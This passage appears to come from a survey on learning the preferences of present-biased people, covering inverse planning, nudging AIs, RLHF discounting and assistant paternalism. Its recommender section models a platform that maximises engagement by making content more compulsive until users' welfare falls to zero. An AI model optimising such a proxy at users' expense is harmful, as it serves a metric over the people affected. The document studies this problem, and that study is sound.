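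In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them. An observer therefore learned almost nothing about which set the driver had (0.004 nats, where the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds provides 0.69). A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much the driver valued speed, and the observer learned 0.70 nats.

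This benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were often worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. But the model did not have to be exact. In many cases the observer still did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength, or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

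This evidence is indirect for hyperbolic discounting. Chan and colleagues used Alexander and Brown's approximate rule and did not separate naive agents from sophisticated ones. Still, their findings and those of Shah and colleagues suggest that modelling a small set of psychologically plausible biases, and estimating their strengths from the data, is more promising than assuming rationality or learning the planner from scratch. Evans and colleagues take essentially this approach.

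### Tests on real people

There is still very little evidence that any of these methods recovers what real people want. The closest recent work concerns limited foresight. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people who steered a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. A second network sets the weight of each policy in each situation.

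On held-out episodes, the method's most likely action matched the participant's 65% of the time in the pedestrian task and 72% in the driving task, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The inferred planning depth also correlated with participants' reports of anxiety and impulsive action.

These results show that modelling foresight improves prediction, but predicting what people do is different from finding out what they value. The learned rewards were consistent with those from the standard algorithm, so most of the improvement probably came from the model of planning. The method also accounts for how far ahead people look but not for how their preferences change over time, and on the highway it distinguished horizons of only 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

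Other recent work models more kinds of human limitations but does not test the models on people with conflicting preferences. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer which objects a driver tends to notice, using simulated drivers in traffic scenes from real roads. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study someone who is still learning how to get what she wants, so her early choices are poor evidence of her goals. They prove that some algorithms can infer her rewards under certain assumptions about how she improves, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

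Chan and colleagues explain that direct tests are hard because an experimenter can neither assign a bias to a person nor observe the person's true rewards to check the inference. The person's own reports of those rewards may be biased too. Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate present bias from decisions such as whether to have a mammogram.

A researcher could partly test a model of someone's preferences without knowing her true rewards. He could infer her preferences from her choices on the day, and check whether they predict what she chooses in advance and what she would pay to restrict her later choices. The model that treats the smoker's habit as a simple preference would fail this test, even though it predicts her daily smoking perfectly.

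## Helping people whose short-term and long-term preferences conflict

An accurate model of how a person discounts can predict what she will do, but an assistant that acts for her must also decide which of her preferences to serve. Suppose an assistant manages bookings for the naive person in the gym example. If it plans with her discount function and restarts the curve at every step, as she does, it buys the membership and then cancels her session, so she is no better off than without help. An assistant that keeps to the plan she preferred at the start holds her to the session. Both assistants use the correct k, so we can't choose between them by measuring her discounting more precisely.

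### Deciding when to nudge

Moore and colleagues study an AI that nudges the person but leaves the choice to her. Their example is a phone app for someone who should do physiotherapy exercises but is tempted to watch television. They build on *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024), in which an AI can briefly make a person more patient, for instance by guiding her to imagine future events as if they were happening now. In Moore and colleagues' version, a nudge lowers her discounting parameter k for one step.

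The simulated person moves through a small MDP that contains a goal worth 1 and distractions that are worth less but may be closer. The AI is rewarded when she reaches the goal, penalized when she ends at a distraction, and penalized slightly for each nudge. It misses an intervention if it doesn't nudge where an AI with the correct hyperbolic model would, and makes a needless one if it nudges where that AI wouldn't. Moore and colleagues consider missed interventions worse because the person fails to reach her goal, while a needless nudge only annoys her.

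Planning with a hyperbolic model takes a lot of computation, so they look for an exponential model that never misses an intervention. Suppose the person is ℓ steps from a distraction worth r and ℓ + Δ steps from the goal. A reward on the next step counts in full, so she goes for the distraction when

r ≥ [1 + k(ℓ − 1)] / [1 + k(ℓ + Δ − 1)].

An exponential model predicts this when r ≥ γ^Δ. To predict every lapse, its threshold must not be higher than hers, so

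γ ≤ ( [1 + k(ℓ − 1)] / [1 + k(ℓ + Δ − 1)] )^(1/Δ).

The right-hand side is smallest at ℓ = Δ = 1, where it equals 1/(1 + k). Setting γ to this value is therefore "safe" at every distance, and the AI needs to know only k to calculate it. The value is also d(1), the steepest proportional fall in a single step anywhere on the hyperbola. An AI that uses an exponential curve falling this steeply at every step never overestimates how willing she is to wait for the goal.

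The guarantee also requires the AI to assume that a nudge removes all discounting. Otherwise, it might expect the nudge to fail and stay silent. The proof assumes that each action has a known result, that effort along the way carries no penalty, and that the person never chooses at random.

The mean-hazard shortcut, γ = e^(−k), is always below 1/(1 + k), so it is also safe, but it predicts more lapses that would not happen. The table shows this for k = 1, with the distraction one step away and the goal three steps away, assuming a nudge is strong enough to work. She gives in when the distraction is worth at least 1/3.

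| Value of the distraction | Without a nudge, she chooses | AI with γ = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 | AI with safe γ = 0.5 | AI with γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | The goal | Needless nudge | No nudge | No nudge |
| 0.3 | The goal | Needless nudge | Needless nudge | No nudge |
| 0.4 | The distraction | Nudge | Nudge | Missed |

### Why the wrong model did better

Moore and colleagues then relaxed most of these assumptions in 1,000 random tasks with 8 to 20 states, running each task five times. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically, with k between 0.1 and 5, and were Boltzmann-rational. The AI had to learn from experience where each action led.

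Over 100 episodes, the AI with the safe γ earned more reward than one that was given the person's true k and approximated her hyperbolic Q-values by averaging over 500 discount factors. The hyperbolic AI predicted her Q-values more accurately but missed more interventions. It still earned less with up to 2,000 discount factors or with other ways of averaging. When the researchers also gave it the true transitions, it did as well as an AI given full information.

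The likely reason is that the AI loses 2 points if the person ends at a distraction instead of the goal, many times what it loses for a nudge. While its map of the environment is still poor, the AI will sometimes misjudge what she is about to do. If its model underestimates her patience, it will make more needless nudges but miss fewer that she needs. This only helps up to a point. An AI that nudged at every step had a needless-intervention rate of 0.8, compared with 0.075 for the mean-hazard model, and earned little.

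The experiment does not show that the exponential curve itself helped. The AIs with a fixed γ planned as if nudges were fully effective, while the hyperbolic AI used their true and usually weaker effect. Every episode also began in a state where a nudge was the right choice. Both features favour an AI that nudges readily. A hyperbolic AI with an exaggerated k might have done just as well, but Moore and colleagues did not include one.

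The tasks were small, the people were simulated, and the AI knew k. In practice, the AI would have to estimate k from something like a questionnaire about money. If the questionnaire gives 0.2 for someone whose k for exercise is 1, the "safe" γ rises from 0.5 to 0.83. In the task from the table, the AI would then expect her to resist any distraction worth less than 0.69, when she gives in at 0.33. Moore and colleagues also left preference reversals out of their model, so an AI cannot use it to decide when to offer her a commitment. And because the designer chose the goal in all these experiments, they show how to steer a person towards a goal but not whether she wants it.

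### When more engagement means less welfare

This problem arises on a much larger scale in recommender systems, which choose posts and videos for users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform whose operators want users to be happy but assume that the longer users stay, the happier they are.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a long-run self. The impulsive self responds only to the item on the screen, an extreme form of present bias. With probability p, the item triggers the impulsive self, and the user continues to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the long-run self decides whether to stay. The long-run self gets an average value of v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of what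 they could be doing instead. The long-run self is sophisticated, so it opens the app only if it expects the whole visit to be worthwhile.

On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items. After losing interest she sees another p/(1 − p), because she can't leave until an item fails to hook her. Therefore

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

where welfare is the value of the visit to the long-run self. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

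| Content | p | q | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more compulsive still | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session lengths can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making the content more compulsive, sessions get longer until the visit is worth nothing to the user. Any further increase makes her stop visiting.

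Compulsive content may also be more enjoyable, so it is not always bad. If v = 1.5 + 0.5p, for example, welfare rises from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at p = 0.90, where sessions are longest. Engagement can also be misleading when users are not acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may hold a user's interest when one short video would have served her better.

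Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they want to spend on the platform. If a user wants 10 items and watches 14, the 4 unwanted items imply that p/(1 − p) = 4, so p = 0.8. But the platform should not just minimise unwanted use, since users who never visit have none. In the example where v rises with p, the best content still causes about 1.2 unwanted items per session. The platform could also ask users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and compulsive.

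Kleinberg and colleagues do not fit their theoretical model to data from a platform. They also assume that the long-run self's preferences are the user's real ones.

### Learning from comparisons

Asking people to judge behaviour may not avoid the problem of impulsive choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two segments of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot or two chatbot replies, and a program learns a reward function that explains their answers. The usual model adds up the rewards in each segment and assumes that people choose Boltzmann-rationally between the totals. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most existing work leaves discounting out of these sums.

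After the reward is learned, training often discounts it. For example, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a predicted human reward to the environment's own and weights the total at step t by γ^t. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions that other projects use γ = 1. The people who made the comparisons may have weighted later rewards in some other way.

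Suppose a rater discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.2. One clip starts with a reward worth 1 to her, and the other has a reward worth 2 after ten steps, which she values at 0.67 because of the delay. A program that assumes no discounting, given the correct value of the first reward, estimates the second at 0.67 instead of 2. The estimate is too low because it includes the effect of her impatience. If an engineer then trains an agent on this reward function with γ = 0.95, the agent discounts the second reward again for the ten-step delay, to 0.40.

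We don't know whether raters discount like this when they watch a clip, since they aren't the ones waiting for the rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that a rater's discounting is unobservable and probably not exponential. They suggest approximating hyperbolic discounting in reward learning, but call their advice speculative because nobody had studied the question rigorously.

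When each segment is a single step, the comparisons contain no information about γ under the usual model, because the only reward has weight d(0) = 1. Chatbot training commonly treats a whole reply as one step. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) observe that the training of ChatGPT and similar systems of the time also ignored later turns of the conversation, which amounts to γ = 0 between turns. If students prefer full answers to hints, a tutor trained this way will give full answers, even if hints would help them more later.

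In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. For instance, most people would rather see a car scrape a wall while escaping a crash than see one speeding towards the wall, although only the first has been penalised so far. For a segment of n steps with certain outcomes, this shortfall, or regret, is

V\*(start) − [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γ^n V\*(end)],

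where V\* is the value under the best policy. The value of the final state now counts, so γ matters even for a single step. If people follow this model, unlimited comparisons reveal which policies are best even when γ is unknown. The regret model also predicted people's choices better than the usual one in a dataset of 1,812 comparisons by 50 people. But the task had no discounting, so this says little about how raters treat delay.

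If the regret model is right, a program trained on comparisons learns each action's advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), rather than its reward. The 2023 paper shows that an agent can then choose the action with the highest advantage without a γ, because the advantage already accounts for future rewards. The rater's own time preferences determine how much those rewards count.

For a present-biased rater, these preferences depend on when she is asked. In the gym example, exercising is worth 2 more than going home when she judges one step ahead, but 1 less when she has to choose. If the data don't record how far ahead she was judging, the program cannot infer that both answers are honest.

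Designers can remove some of the ambiguity by showing raters complete runs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the two models agree when both segments start in the same state, have deterministic outcomes and continue to the end of the task. Raters then have no later outcomes to consider, but they may still discount later rewards within the segments.

### Whose preference should count?

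The smoker from the previous section discounts with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and a cigarette gives her 5 units of pleasure now and 8 units of harm later. Should an assistant that does her shopping buy cigarettes?

If it serves her long-run self, it ignores β, values the cigarette at −3 and doesn't buy it. One argument for this standard is that her judgement is the same on every day except the one when she smokes. But a judgement made in advance can also be wrong, because people easily underestimate a craving or a pain they aren't feeling. Someone who plans to give birth without pain relief may have good reason to change her mind during labour.

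A hyperbolic discounter may not have a single long-run view. In the earlier choice between 100 and 110 a day later, her preference depended on how far away the rewards were, so the assistant's designer would have to decide how far ahead of the rewards to judge her preference.

An assistant that serves the smoker's present self values the cigarette at +1 and buys it. The assistant respects her choices this way and needs no theory of her mistakes. But every day she wants to smoke that day and stop later, so serving her present self each day leads to a lifetime of smoking, which she would reject on any day if asked about her future.

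The assistant could act only when all the smoker's selves agree. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard like this in 2009. Under their standard, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If each cigarette does 8 units of harm, the smoker's selves all reject one that gives less than 4 units of pleasure and all accept one that gives more than 8. They disagree about cigarettes that give between 4 and 8. The standard is cautious, but it gives no answer when her selves disagree, as they do about her actual cigarettes, which give 5.

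The assistant can also ask her which preference to follow, and she might answer with an instruction such as "don't buy me cigarettes, even if I ask." But she may say she wants to quit because that is the respectable answer, even if it isn't true. The assistant also has to know what to do when she withdraws the instruction during a craving.

### The objection from paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them. On this view, the assistant should not refuse to buy the cigarettes, even if it is right about her long-run interests. The assistant may also be wrong about those interests, since an observer can easily mistake an unusual taste, or confusion about a difficult choice, for a bias. A company whose assistant serves millions of people could impose its own idea of a good life on all of them and justify this as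 correcting for β.

One reply is that some systems can't stay neutral. A recommender has to put something at the top of the page, and if it ranks by engagement, it favours users' short-term preferences. This is a good reason to choose defaults with users' long-term preferences in mind, but it does not justify preventing users from choosing something else.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges on the grounds that they leave people free to choose. This defense works well for a reminder that exercise will help someone return to a sport she loves, because the reminder gives her a true and relevant reason to exercise. The defense is less convincing for a nudge that works by making her more patient. The designer could then cite her changed preference as proof that the nudge was right, but a designer who wanted to make her less patient could use the same argument.

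I think the best reply is to require the person's consent, which she can withdraw only after a delay. Suppose the smoker blocks her own cigarette orders and can lift the block with one day's notice. Lifting it would only give her a cigarette tomorrow, which she values today at −1.5, so she leaves the block in place. If she were not present-biased and simply liked smoking, she could give notice and wait a day. A hyperbolic discounter may need longer notice, more than nine days in the example with 100 and 110.

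A naive person may never ask for a block, because she expects to stop tomorrow anyway. The assistant could keep a record of these predictions, show her how often they have been wrong, and offer the block again. If she still declines the block, the assistant should buy the cigarettes.
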